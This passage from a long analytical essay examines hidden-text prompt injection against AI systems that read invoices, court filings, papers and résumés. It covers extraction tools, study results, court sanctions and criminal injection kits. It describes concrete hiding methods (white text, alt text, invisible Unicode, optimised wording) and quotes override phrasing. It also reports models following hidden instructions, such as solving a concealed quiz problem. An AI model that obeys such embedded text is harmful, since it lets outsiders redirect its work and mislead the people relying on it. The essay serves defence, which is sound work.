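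*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a test document that looks like an ordinary compliance report but contains a false claim, in Word's Hidden format, that the company holds a security certificate. MarkItDown and python-docx, two common tools for reading Word files, both returned the claim as a normal part of the report. A second false claim, that the vendor was approved, was in a drawing's alternative text, which describes the picture for people who cannot see it.

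Word readers can also miss visible text. The same study found that tools which read only the main body of a document leave out footers, headers, footnotes, text boxes and insertions still marked as tracked changes. If a supplier puts its payment terms in the footer, such a tool won't pass them to the model, even though the clerk can see them.

Converting the file to PDF would restore the footer, but white text would still reach the model unless the pipeline read only the page images. OpenAI recommends conversion to preserve charts, and its API would still extract the PDF's text along with the images.

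### Invoice-capture products

Many companies run invoices through a capture product before a language model processes them. The capture product turns each document into text and fields for other software. The best public evidence on these products comes from manuals and support forums rather than from tests like Liu and Ming's.

*Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) compares both main methods on invoices, giving models either a picture of the invoice or text extracted by Docling. Docling in its text mode was one of the six tools that passed on white text in Liu and Ming's tests, so a company that used it to convert invoices would probably be exposed to hidden text too.

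UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, lets customers choose among three PDF settings in *Digitize Document*. "Yes" applies OCR to every page, "No" takes only the typed text, and the default, "Auto", takes the typed text and applies OCR only to images within the file. White text is still typed text, so the default should pass it on. UiPath suggests "Yes" as a way to improve accuracy when logos or hidden images spoil the output, but that setting should also keep white text out.

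Google's capture product has a similar optional feature, described in Google Cloud's *Enterprise Document OCR*. It takes text directly from a PDF and merges it with OCR results for any parts that have no digital text. Google advertises that this works even with extreme font sizes and "partially hidden text". That is useful when a stamp covers part of an address, but it is also close to what an attacker would want.

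Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence appears to work differently. In the Microsoft support forum post *Is every doc, even editable pdf, is processing with a OCR*, Mejia (2025) asked whether the service extracts the text of digital PDFs directly. A Microsoft moderator replied that it runs OCR on every document and does not rely on the text layer, which may be missing or wrongly encoded. An AI-generated answer on the same page states the opposite.

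An older complaint, Martin P's *Document Intelligence PDF text data usage* (2023), supports the moderator. Martin P was processing invoices written mostly in Cyrillic and noticed that a new version of the service had started to make mistakes. The old version returned long reference codes correctly, apparently from the text layer. The new one made typical OCR errors, confusing the digit 1 with a lower-case L, and Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. A company might therefore prefer the text layer for invoices, because one wrong character in an account number can misdirect a payment or make it fail.

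A business can test its own pipeline by submitting a dummy invoice that hides three different harmless words, one in white text, one in tiny text and one off the page, and then searching the extracted text for them. The test needs to use the same settings and route to the model as real invoices, and the business should repeat it with Word files and long PDFs, and after software updates. Asking the model whether it received the words is less reliable, because its answer may omit words that were in its input.

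## What models do with hidden text once they have read it

Once a pipeline extracts the white sentence from an invoice, the sentence becomes part of the prompt, in the same kind of tokens as the total and the due date. Its effect then depends on whether the model obeys or believes it, which is the second of the four conditions.

### How models learn to rank instructions

A model's reply is a chain of predictions, each of which takes in the whole prompt:

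**P(reply) = P(token 1 | operator's text, document) × P(token 2 | operator's text, document, token 1) × …**

The vertical bar means "given". The operator's text and the document both appear to its right, so a sentence from the supplier can change the probabilities just as a sentence from the company can.

A model has to read an invoice to summarise it, so model makers can't take the document out of this formula. Instead, they label the parts of the prompt and train the model to treat them differently. Developers send a prompt as a series of messages, with markers showing whether each one came from the operator, the user or a tool such as a web search. In many training examples, a web page or document contains a stray command, and the maker rewards replies that carry on with the original task. In others, the operator's and user's instructions conflict, and the maker rewards replies that follow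 the operator's. AI companies call the resulting ranking an instruction hierarchy. It usually puts the maker's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and gives commands in documents no authority.

This training makes a command in a document much less likely to affect the reply, but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. Because the model has learned from examples, a command with an unfamiliar wording, language or position may still get through. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct attempts to override the hierarchy but 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. If these are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

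The training also relies on correct labels. A simple invoice tool may paste the extracted text into the user's message, straight after the request, so the supplier's hidden sentence gets the same label as the clerk's own words.

Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have a weakness of this kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on all of the card's prompt injection tests, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the weakness affects text that staff paste in themselves, and that resistance improved for web pages and tools. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text as an area where the model differs from Opus 5. A developer could probably reduce the risk by having the model fetch the invoice through a tool,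 so that the text is labeled as coming from that tool.

### Ignoring, reporting, following and repeating

Suppose the hidden sentence tells the model to end its summary with "marigold". The model may ignore the sentence, report it to the clerk, or follow it and add the word. If the sentence instead states that the finance director approved the bill on 3 March, the model has no instruction to follow, but it may repeat the claim as fact.

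When a model ignores the hidden sentence, the clerk can't tell from its output whether it received the sentence at all. A warning from the model would reveal the sentence, but the clerk may never see the warning. Many invoice tools keep only a few fields from the model's output, such as the supplier and the amount, and may discard a warning if they have no field for it.

Models also differ in how they refuse. Reco, a security company, compared two Anthropic models with nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually pointed out the injected instruction, explained what was suspicious and declined to follow it. Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61 per cent of all tests, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. In accounts payable, an empty response would block the instruction but leave a bill unprocessed with no explanation.

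### The quiz with a sixth problem

A single reply can combine several of these outcomes. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a test with two versions of an algebra quiz. The printed pages looked the same, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. One PDF had extra material in its text layer. Some of it was addressed to an AI solver, asking it to name its provider and version, to deal with a cryptographic signature and to include a phrase from *The Shining*. There was also an ordinary sixth problem:

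**t² − 11t + 24 = 0**

Howard gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved only the visible problems when given the ordinary file. When given the doctored file, they also solved the hidden sixth problem, factoring it into (t − 3)(t − 8) to get t = 3 or t = 8.

Neither assistant printed the film phrase, carried out the signing request or visibly named its model. Both noted that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the page. Codex wrote that it was treating notes directed at AI as content rather than instructions, but it still solved the sixth problem.

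The hidden problem probably succeeded because it looked like part of the job. The user had asked for answers to the quiz, and this was a quiz question. An invoice could similarly have a hidden third line, perhaps a delivery charge, below the paper and the toner. A tool that lists every item on the bill might include the charge even if the hidden text contained no instructions.

The test produced only four answer sheets, one for each combination of assistant and file, so it cannot show how often this happens. Howard also had no control over how either assistant read the PDFs.

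### Why a false fact can succeed where a command fails

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model how to handle instructions from unauthorized sources. It does not cover false facts, because when a clerk asks for a summary, the model's task is to repeat what the document says.

False facts also look less suspicious. The evidence that a sentence provides follows from Bayes' rule:

**odds of an attack after reading the sentence = odds before × (how often attackers write it ÷ how often honest suppliers write it)**

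Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is hostile, and an order for an AI model to disregard its instructions is 500 times as common in hostile invoices as in honest ones. An invoice containing that order then has about a one in three chance of being hostile (odds of 500 to 999). If a note that someone has approved the bill is only twice as common in hostile invoices, an invoice containing the note has about a one in 500 chance of being hostile (odds of 2 to 999). These numbers are invented, but they show why a model or a filter can learn to react to the order and still let the note through.

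Liu and Ming's results fit this explanation, since a service that ever repeated one of their false claims usually did so in most trials. But those claims were harmless and easy to believe, and services might repeat a claim less often if it contradicted the rest of the document.

### Hidden orders to AI reviewers

Hidden commands can still work well, especially when the model is asked for an opinion. Most of the large experiments are about peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers, because some authors were hiding requests for praise in real papers by mid-2025.

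*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a short test of one such request on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers added the request to several papers and repeated the test five times. The request had no clear effect. GPT-4o still listed negative points, even though the request was to leave them out, and its reviews were equally positive with and without the hidden text.

Keuper ran a much larger experiment with 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Ten models reviewed each paper three times: once unchanged, once with a sentence before it that praised the paper and asked for high scores, and once with a sentence before it that criticised the paper and asked for low scores. The table gives results for five of the models. Its last column shows the share of reviews whose overall rating was not on the conference's scale, for example a 4 when the choices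 were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

| Model | Accepted, no injection | Accepted, praise | Accepted, criticism | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% | 60% |

The injected criticism is the better test, because several models accepted nearly every paper before any text was injected. Human reviewers gave positive ratings only 43 per cent of the time. The criticism caused five of the ten models to go from accepting at least half of the papers to accepting none.

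The three models that barely reacted to the hidden text also gave invalid ratings in more than half of their reviews. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, a business that chooses a model because it fills in forms reliably may also be more exposed to a supplier's hidden commands.

The injections changed the ratings and the lists of strengths and weaknesses, but had little effect on the summaries of the papers. An accurate summary of an invoice is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the recommendation below it.

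Keuper probably made the attack easier by putting the injected sentence directly at the start of the user's message, ahead of the extracted paper, instead of extracting it from white text in a PDF. A model trained to rank instructions by source might therefore treat the sentence as the user's own request.

In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) added a sentence in white text to the bottom of the first page of 484 papers accepted by ICML. The sentence was an instruction to reject the paper with a low score, and they wrote it in four languages. They then extracted the text of each paper and gave the first 6,000 characters to Llama 3, an open model that they ran on a laptop. The model returned a score out of 10 and a decision.

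| Language of the hidden order | Average change in score | Decisions that became harsher | Papers that went from acceptance to strong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% | 52.5% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% | 42.4% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% | 22.1% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% | 0% |

The researchers think Llama 3 may follow instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers do much of the training for this in English. Alternatively, extraction may have garbled the Arabic, whose letters join and run from right to left.

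In the Arabic results, decisions changed for 37 per cent of the papers, in both directions, even though the average score hardly moved. The researchers had set the model to give the same answer to the same input, so random variation does not explain the changes. Adding almost any sentence may push a borderline paper one way or the other, and an experiment that counts every changed decision as a successful attack would include such cases. The effect of the English order is far too large to be explained this way.

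The study covers one open model, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. The paper's text was in the user's message, as it would be in a simple invoice tool. Newer models may not be safe in the same task, since most of those the ICML organisers tested in 2026 still usually followed hidden instructions.

### Invisible characters and tools

A model has to decode invisible Unicode characters before it can follow instructions written in them, which isn't necessary with white letters. *Reverse CAPTCHA*, a March 2026 study by Marcus Graves, found that models follow such instructions far more often when they have tools, a finding that has been widely repeated.

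Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible request to reply with a particular wrong answer. Five models answered them, with and without a tool for running Python programs. Graves counted a model as compliant if it gave only the hidden answer.

| Model | Compliance without the tool | Compliance with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
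| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped because a model could write a short program to decode the characters. Decoding tag characters takes one subtraction per letter.

These averages include tests in which the operator's part of the prompt included a hint that hidden characters were present, and often instructions for decoding them. A supplier who controls only an invoice could not add that hint. When there was no hint, compliance was at most 1.1 per cent without the tool and between 0 and 11 per cent with it. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what the models can decode when told to.

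The kind of invisible character that worked better also depended on the model. With hints and the tool, Claude Opus 4 followed every request written in tag characters but only 48 to 68 per cent of those written in binary with zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the binary requests and almost none of those in tag characters.

Some of the requests also told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Compliance was lower with this wording for Opus 4 (23.9 per cent, compared with 32.0 without it) and GPT-5.2 (6.1 per cent, compared with 11.8), perhaps because both companies had trained their models against the phrase. For Sonnet 4, compliance seemed to be higher with the wording (59.6 per cent, compared with 43.7). However, every request with this wording came with full decoding rules, while the milder requests appear to include the tests without hints, where compliance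 was low. The wording may therefore not have raised Sonnet 4's compliance, and it may have lowered compliance in the other two models by more than these differences.

An invoice tool that only extracts fields has little need for Python, but an agent that reconciles a bill against a spreadsheet may well have access to it. The agent would not need to decode white text.

### Have models outgrown hidden commands?

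Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* (January 2026) told marketers that the trick no longer works on models, which now treat hidden commands as ordinary words. The article describes one test, using a blog post with a hidden instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. ChatGPT and Perplexity both summarised the post, and neither summary showed any sign of the instruction.

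That test is weak because the command was crude and the author tried it on only two assistants, without checking whether either had received the hidden text. The author acknowledges that hidden text seems to work on some academic reviewing software.

Other figures from that winter contradict the claim. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models. A single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attacks succeeded in up to 92 per cent of cases.

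If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent in ten attempts, close to the measured figure, and 99 per cent in 100 attempts, far above the measured figure. Some test cases must have been much harder to break than others, and more attempts helped mainly with the easier ones. An average success rate can hide a few tasks in which an attack works nearly every time.

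The success rate of injections also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of success rose to 78.6 per cent over 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

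The results improved a good deal over the following months.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, single attempts by a program that adapts its attacks | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
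| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | about 2.9% |

The coding results for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and the next three rows from The Decoder. The last row is 100 minus Cross's figure. Opus 4.8 looks worse at coding than the older Opus 4.6, but the two tests may have used attackers of different strength. The fall from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent is a better sign of progress, because both figures come from the same test.

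Attacks could still succeed even though none did in the 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, up to 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios could be vulnerable, at 95 per cent confidence. Real attackers may also use methods the testers did not try. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

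Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is more resistant to injection than Opus 5, except, apparently, when it comes to pasted text. Cheaper models have also improved, which matters for invoices because companies often use them for repetitive work. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks.

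The table has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the companies' strongest public models at the end of 2026, and a score for one model does not apply to another. The tests also count commands that a model carries out, mostly while it works as an agent, so they provide little evidence of whether it will repeat a false approval date from an invoice.

So the January article was wrong about determined attackers when it appeared. By late 2026 it was more accurate for crude commands and the best models, but it did not address false facts.

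A very low attack success rate may reflect the attack that the testers chose. *Hidden in Memory* tested whether a document could plant a false memory in an assistant that keeps notes about its user. It used 200 documents in 20 languages and two kinds of attack. Against GPT-5.5, one attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and the other 99.5 per cent. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 0 and 66 per cent.

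The operator's instructions also made a large difference. A simple warning in the prompt lowered the stronger attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 only to 94 per cent, but a warning refined by an automatic method lowered it to zero. With the refined warning in place, a modified version of the attack still worked 4.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 55.5 per cent against Kimi K2.6.

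## How little skill the attack takes

A sender can hide a sentence in an invoice by typing it in plain language in a word processor such as Word, changing its colour to white and saving the document as a PDF. The sender then needs only an address to send the file to, because accounts payable departments ask outsiders to send them files. The attack doesn't require writing code, stealing a password or breaking into the company's network.

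The sender doesn't need to know which model will read the invoice either. In a study of résumés, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an applicant knows employers use automated screening but cannot see the software, its prompt or how it reads files. They name Adobe Acrobat and LaTeX, a typesetting program, as tools sufficient to hide the text. The wording takes no special knowledge. *AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the law firm Mintz, points out that attackers use ordinary language instead of malicious code.

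### Malware, deception and hidden text

Criminals already attack accounts payable departments with malware and with lies.

| | Malware in an attachment | Deceiving a clerk | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender prepares | A program that will run on the recipient's computer | A believable story | A sentence and a change of formatting |
| What must happen next | The file gets past the scanners, and a person or a software flaw sets it off | The clerk believes the story and acts on it | All four conditions hold |
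| What the sender learns from a failure | Sometimes which defence stopped it | Often a reply or a question | Usually nothing |

Malware takes the most skill to write, and it can stop working when a software company fixes the flaw it uses or when scanners are updated to recognise the file. Hidden text contains no program for a scanner to recognise. *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, describes a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement that contained a request for an AI agent to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, which checks files with many companies' malware scanners, found nothing wrong with the PDF.

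Deceiving a clerk doesn't require code either. A fraudster can e-mail a false change of bank account, but the clerk may find the message odd and phone the real supplier. A clerk who opens an invoice with hidden text sees a normal bill and has no reason to be suspicious at that stage. But a fraudster writing to a person can answer questions and change the story, while the sender of hidden text gets one chance per file and rarely finds out what the model did with it. Hidden text is therefore easy to try, but it may not be a better way to steal money. Proofpoint suspects that most criminals have not switched to attacking AI systems because deceiving people still works so well.

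### The Brazilian lawyers

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers over a sentence in their petition written in white capital letters on a white background. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article by Sagin for the bar association of another Brazilian state, describes the case. The lawyers were claiming about R$842,500 (Brazilian reais) for a worker. The hidden sentence, which had a misspelled first word, was an instruction for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other instructions.

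Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* presents the hidden sentence as an attack on the court's own software. The wording fits the defendant's software better, since the defendant is the one who contests a petition. The defendant never responded, so no AI tool drafted a weak defence. The court still fined the lawyers 10 per cent of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000, half the legal maximum. It ruled that the offence was complete when they filed the document, whether or not the hidden sentence had any effect.

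Accounts differ on how the court found it. *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, credits Galileu, an AI system that Brazilian labour courts use. Sagin, who quotes the judgment at length, writes that the court noticed irregularities in the document and changed the colour of the letters. A law professor's post that Tom's Hardware quotes also credits the judge. If Galileu did flag the sentence, it received the hidden text but did not obey it.

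Other cases soon followed. In June, Tavares reported on hidden text in court documents in the states of São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba (*A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, 2026). A lawyer in Paraíba was fined about R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026).

In September the technology office of Brazil's Supreme Court alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to white text in an appeal. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer had inserted the same passage twice. In more than 400 words, it argued the lawyer's side and suggested how the court should rule, so it was more like a legal brief than a command. The lawyer admitted hiding it and blamed distress that the lower courts had not considered the point. Zanin and another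 justice, Alexandre de Moraes, voted for a fine of R$3,242. The text probably did not influence Zanin's decision, because he said he does not use AI to analyse cases. Less than a week later, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands, according to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026).

By November the Superior Court of Justice, a separate high court, had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. In *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, Bonin (2026) quotes Luis Felipe Salomão, a justice on the court, as saying that the systems the court uses every day have barriers against this kind of fraud. Sagin had been more sceptical about Brazilian courts in general, arguing that their public documentation describes human review and record-keeping rather than software that cleans incoming PDFs.

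### The litigant in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, the plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, had no lawyer. He hid white text in his Connecticut court motions asking AI models to agree with them. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the court's finding that the text also asked for a clerk's earlier ruling to be treated as an error. Elliott did not write the text carefully. One passage breaks off mid-sentence and starts again, and he told the court that part of the text had ended up in a second filing through a copying mistake.

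*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed the unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling.

Elliott called the text an audit to find out whether anyone was really reading the motions, some of which the court had rejected with the single word "denied". *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an e-mail in which Elliott argued that only two outcomes were possible. Either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would respond to it and so reveal it. Instead, a person noticed the gap on the page.

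After the court warned against concealed text, Elliott hid more of it, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip, and called this a joke. The judge did not find the explanations credible and withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott now has to file on paper, which prevents this kind of concealment because a printed page has no text layer and white text doesn't show up in print.

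### Researchers and job applicants

Computer scientists have also hidden instructions in preprints, which are research papers made public before formal peer review. Their expertise makes them weaker evidence that beginners can do this, but their method was no more advanced. Lrytas reports that in 2025 the journal *Nature* found 18 computer-science preprints with instructions for AI reviewers in white text or in type too small to read. Some asked for an entirely positive review, and others asked the reviewer not to mention weaknesses. The authors listed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries. To know whether the instructions worked, someone would have to find out which reviewers gave the papers to an AI tool. Experiments on AI reviewers show only that such text can sway some models.

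Job applicants are the largest group. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in 1 per cent of the résumés they searched, or 2,030 documents. Most of these contained false facts rather than instructions. Based on the shares they report, only about 140 contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400 of all the résumés searched.

Those instructions were crude. About 28 per cent were simple demands, one of them only two words asking for the job. Around 60 per cent combined several well-known tricks, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and then to recommend the applicant. The researchers found no instructions that had been refined with software to work on a particular model.

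Lack of technical skill seems to stop few people from hiding text. If skill were a barrier, people who work with computers should hide text much more often than others. In the more recent of the two datasets, about 1.26 per cent of technology applicants did so, compared with 1.19 per cent of all applicants. Marketing staff and project managers had above-average rates in both datasets. This evidence is only indirect, because motives also differ between professions.

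Nobody knows how many of these applicants gained anything. Barach cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used the trick. Once many candidates used it, the advantage disappeared, because applicants compete for the same places. This limit may not apply to invoices, which a company can approve without ranking them.

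### Trying is easier than succeeding

The court cases show that almost anyone can attempt hidden-text injection, but they are poor evidence that it works. In Parauapebas, nobody wrote a defence that the hidden text could have weakened. In Connecticut, the court did not use AI to review filings, and in the first Supreme Court case, the justice who received the appeal reported not using AI to analyse cases. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that no AI model is processing the hidden text.

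Public cases are a biased sample, however, because they include only hidden text that somebody found. A lawyer whose hidden sentence weakened the other side's defence would have no reason to mention it, and the other side might never look for it. The cases therefore cannot show how often the attack succeeds.

The skill required depends on what the sender wants to achieve. Making an attempt takes a few minutes with a formatting menu. Succeeding once may take no more skill than that, if the invoice happens to reach a company whose software extracts white text, whose model follows it and whose staff don't check the result. The sender can improve the odds by writing to more companies or choosing the words more carefully. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), a test of AI hiring tools, uses a simple and an advanced version of a hidden text, both plain instructions that need no programming. The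 simple version is an instruction to select an unqualified supermarket cashier. The advanced version adds an instruction to present the cashier's weaknesses in a better light.

Succeeding reliably against a defended system is much harder. The attacker would need to know how the pipeline reads files, which model it uses, what the operator's prompt contains, which output field leads to a payment and who checks that field. A supplier can see almost none of this from outside. An attacker could buy the same invoice software and practise on it, but the target company may use different settings or a different approval routine.

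A skilled attacker can also use software to improve the hidden text. The software changes the wording repeatedly, measures how far the model's reply is from the one the attacker wants, and keeps the changes that bring it closer. Zhang and colleagues describe versions that require full access to the model and others that require only the ability to send it queries. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, but this matters less when the text is hidden.

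### Injection tools for sale

Someone who lacks these skills may be able to buy a tool that does the work. Proofpoint reported in 2026 that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools that generate e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month.

One tool produces e-mails with white text on a white background. Another disguises instructions as the meeting agenda in a calendar invitation. Some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them, so an AI assistant summarising the week's meetings could read the instructions without the victim doing anything. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements, for example in the description attached to an image.

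Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers rather than from attacks. It mentions one real case, which the security team Unit 42 found earlier. The makers of a scam page hid text in its code to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page.

The confidentiality agreement that passed the malware scanners shows how unfinished these tools are. Its instruction sits in a part of the file that an AI agent may never extract, and Proofpoint doubts whether it would work as intended. A buyer could pay $150 for a file whose hidden text is never extracted, when many systems would have extracted white text made in a word processor. For now, the tools probably save time for people sending many different files, rather than giving beginners a reliable attack.

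### Why a low success rate can be enough

Suppose someone sends one doctored invoice to each of 10,000 companies. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier conditions were met.

| Condition | Invented probability | Invoices remaining out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The software extracts the hidden text | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| The model obeys or believes it | 0.05 | 400 |
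| Someone or something acts on the output | 0.3 | 120 |
| No check stops the result | 0.2 | 24 |

In the formula for the four conditions, this is

**P(harm) = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0024**

The sender in this example succeeds 24 times, even though an average company has a 99.76 per cent chance of coming to no harm from the invoice it receives and its managers might reasonably think their defences are good.

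Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each attempt. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, the sender makes a profit on average if

**probability of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt**

If each success brings in $2,000, another invented figure, sending an invoice is profitable as long as it costs less than $4.80. A $150 subscription spread over 10,000 invoices comes to 1.5 cents each. Finding 10,000 companies and making a believable bill for each would cost more than the subscription, but much of the work can be automated. Spam is profitable for the same reason, even though nearly everyone ignores it.

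Punishment can change the result. The Parauapebas lawyers signed their petition, so the court knew whom to fine. If a lawyer in that position has a 1 per cent chance of an R$84,250 fine, the risk adds about R$840 to the average cost of each attempt, before counting any damage to the lawyer's career. A fraudster using a false company name needs just as little skill but is harder to trace, so the average cost of an attempt is much lower.

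The number of attacks also matters to defenders. The share of résumés with hidden text fell in 2025, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that the monthly number in the more recent dataset kept growing because more people were applying.

### Repeated attempts on one company

Sending 1,000 invoices to one company is different from sending one invoice to each of 1,000 companies. If every attempt had an independent 0.24 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be

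**1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 91 per cent**

Attempts on the same company are not independent, because each invoice goes through the same software and approval routine. If the software drops white text from the first invoice, it will probably do the same with the other 999.

As an extreme example, again with invented numbers, suppose the attack works 24 per cent of the time at one company in 100 and never works at the rest. The average success rate is still 0.24 per cent (0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0024), so someone who sends one invoice to each of 10,000 companies can expect about 24 successes. But someone who picks a company at random and sends it 1,000 invoices has only about a 1 per cent chance of any success, because 99 companies in 100 are immune.

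A sender who doesn't care which company pays therefore does better by trying many. The average rate is a poor guide to any one company's risk, which may be close to zero or far above the average. If a company's pipeline is vulnerable, an invoice that works once will probably keep working until somebody notices or the software changes.

A sender can vary repeated attempts by changing the wording, which may get the model to follow the instructions, or by changing the hiding method, which may get the text through extraction. Each failed attempt also gives the company another chance to discover the attack. After the Connecticut court found hidden text in two of Elliott's filings, it found more in the later ones.

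## What hidden text in an invoice can and cannot achieve

A doctored invoice that fools the model has met only the first two of the four conditions. The other two are that something acts on the output and that no check stops it. In accounts payable, both depend largely on routines that companies set up long before language models existed, to catch false bills and honest mistakes.

Suppose a company orders 70 toner cartridges at $120 each and 40 boxes of paper at $35 each. The supplier delivers them and emails a PDF invoice for $9,800 that contains hidden text. The supplier might have added the text, or a criminal might have done so after breaking into the supplier's mailbox and finding the order. One manager at the company can approve bills of up to $10,000, while larger ones also need the finance director's approval.

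### One invoice from inbox to payment

An invoice sent to a shared mailbox first passes through a mail filter. If the filter uses a language model, hidden text could describe the message as harmless. If an AI assistant sorts the mail, hidden text could get it to mark the bill as urgent or send it to the wrong person. Filters also run checks that don't depend on the wording, such as whether the message came from the supplier's domain, but those checks won't help if the criminal is using the supplier's own mailbox. Some companies accept bills only through a website where suppliers log in.

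Capture software then copies the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the bank account into a record. It may also choose a category, such as office supplies, which can determine which manager approves the bill. Hidden text has the most influence at this step, because the record contains whatever the software extracts. A hidden total of $19,800 could replace the visible one. The software can catch this by doing the sum:

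**70 × $120 + 40 × $35 = $8,400 + $1,400 = $9,800**

The sender could get past a check that the line items add up to the total by hiding an extra line, such as $10,000 for installation. A clerk who compares the record with the page would notice that the line isn't on the page, but a clerk who looks only at the record would not.

The invoice number is a less obvious target. Accounts payable software usually blocks a second bill with the same number from the same supplier, so a hidden false number could let the supplier collect twice for one delivery. Many systems therefore also flag bills that share a supplier, an amount and a date.

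Next, the software looks up the supplier in the master file, which lists the company's suppliers and their bank accounts. If the company pays only into the account listed there, a different account in the hidden text can't redirect the money. At most, it produces a warning that the accounts don't match.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company needs a process for updating the file, and fraudsters try to exploit that process. The usual control is a call-back, in which an employee phones the supplier to confirm the change. The employee has to use a number the company already had, because a fraudster could have put a false one on the invoice.

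The software then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. For each line, the test is roughly

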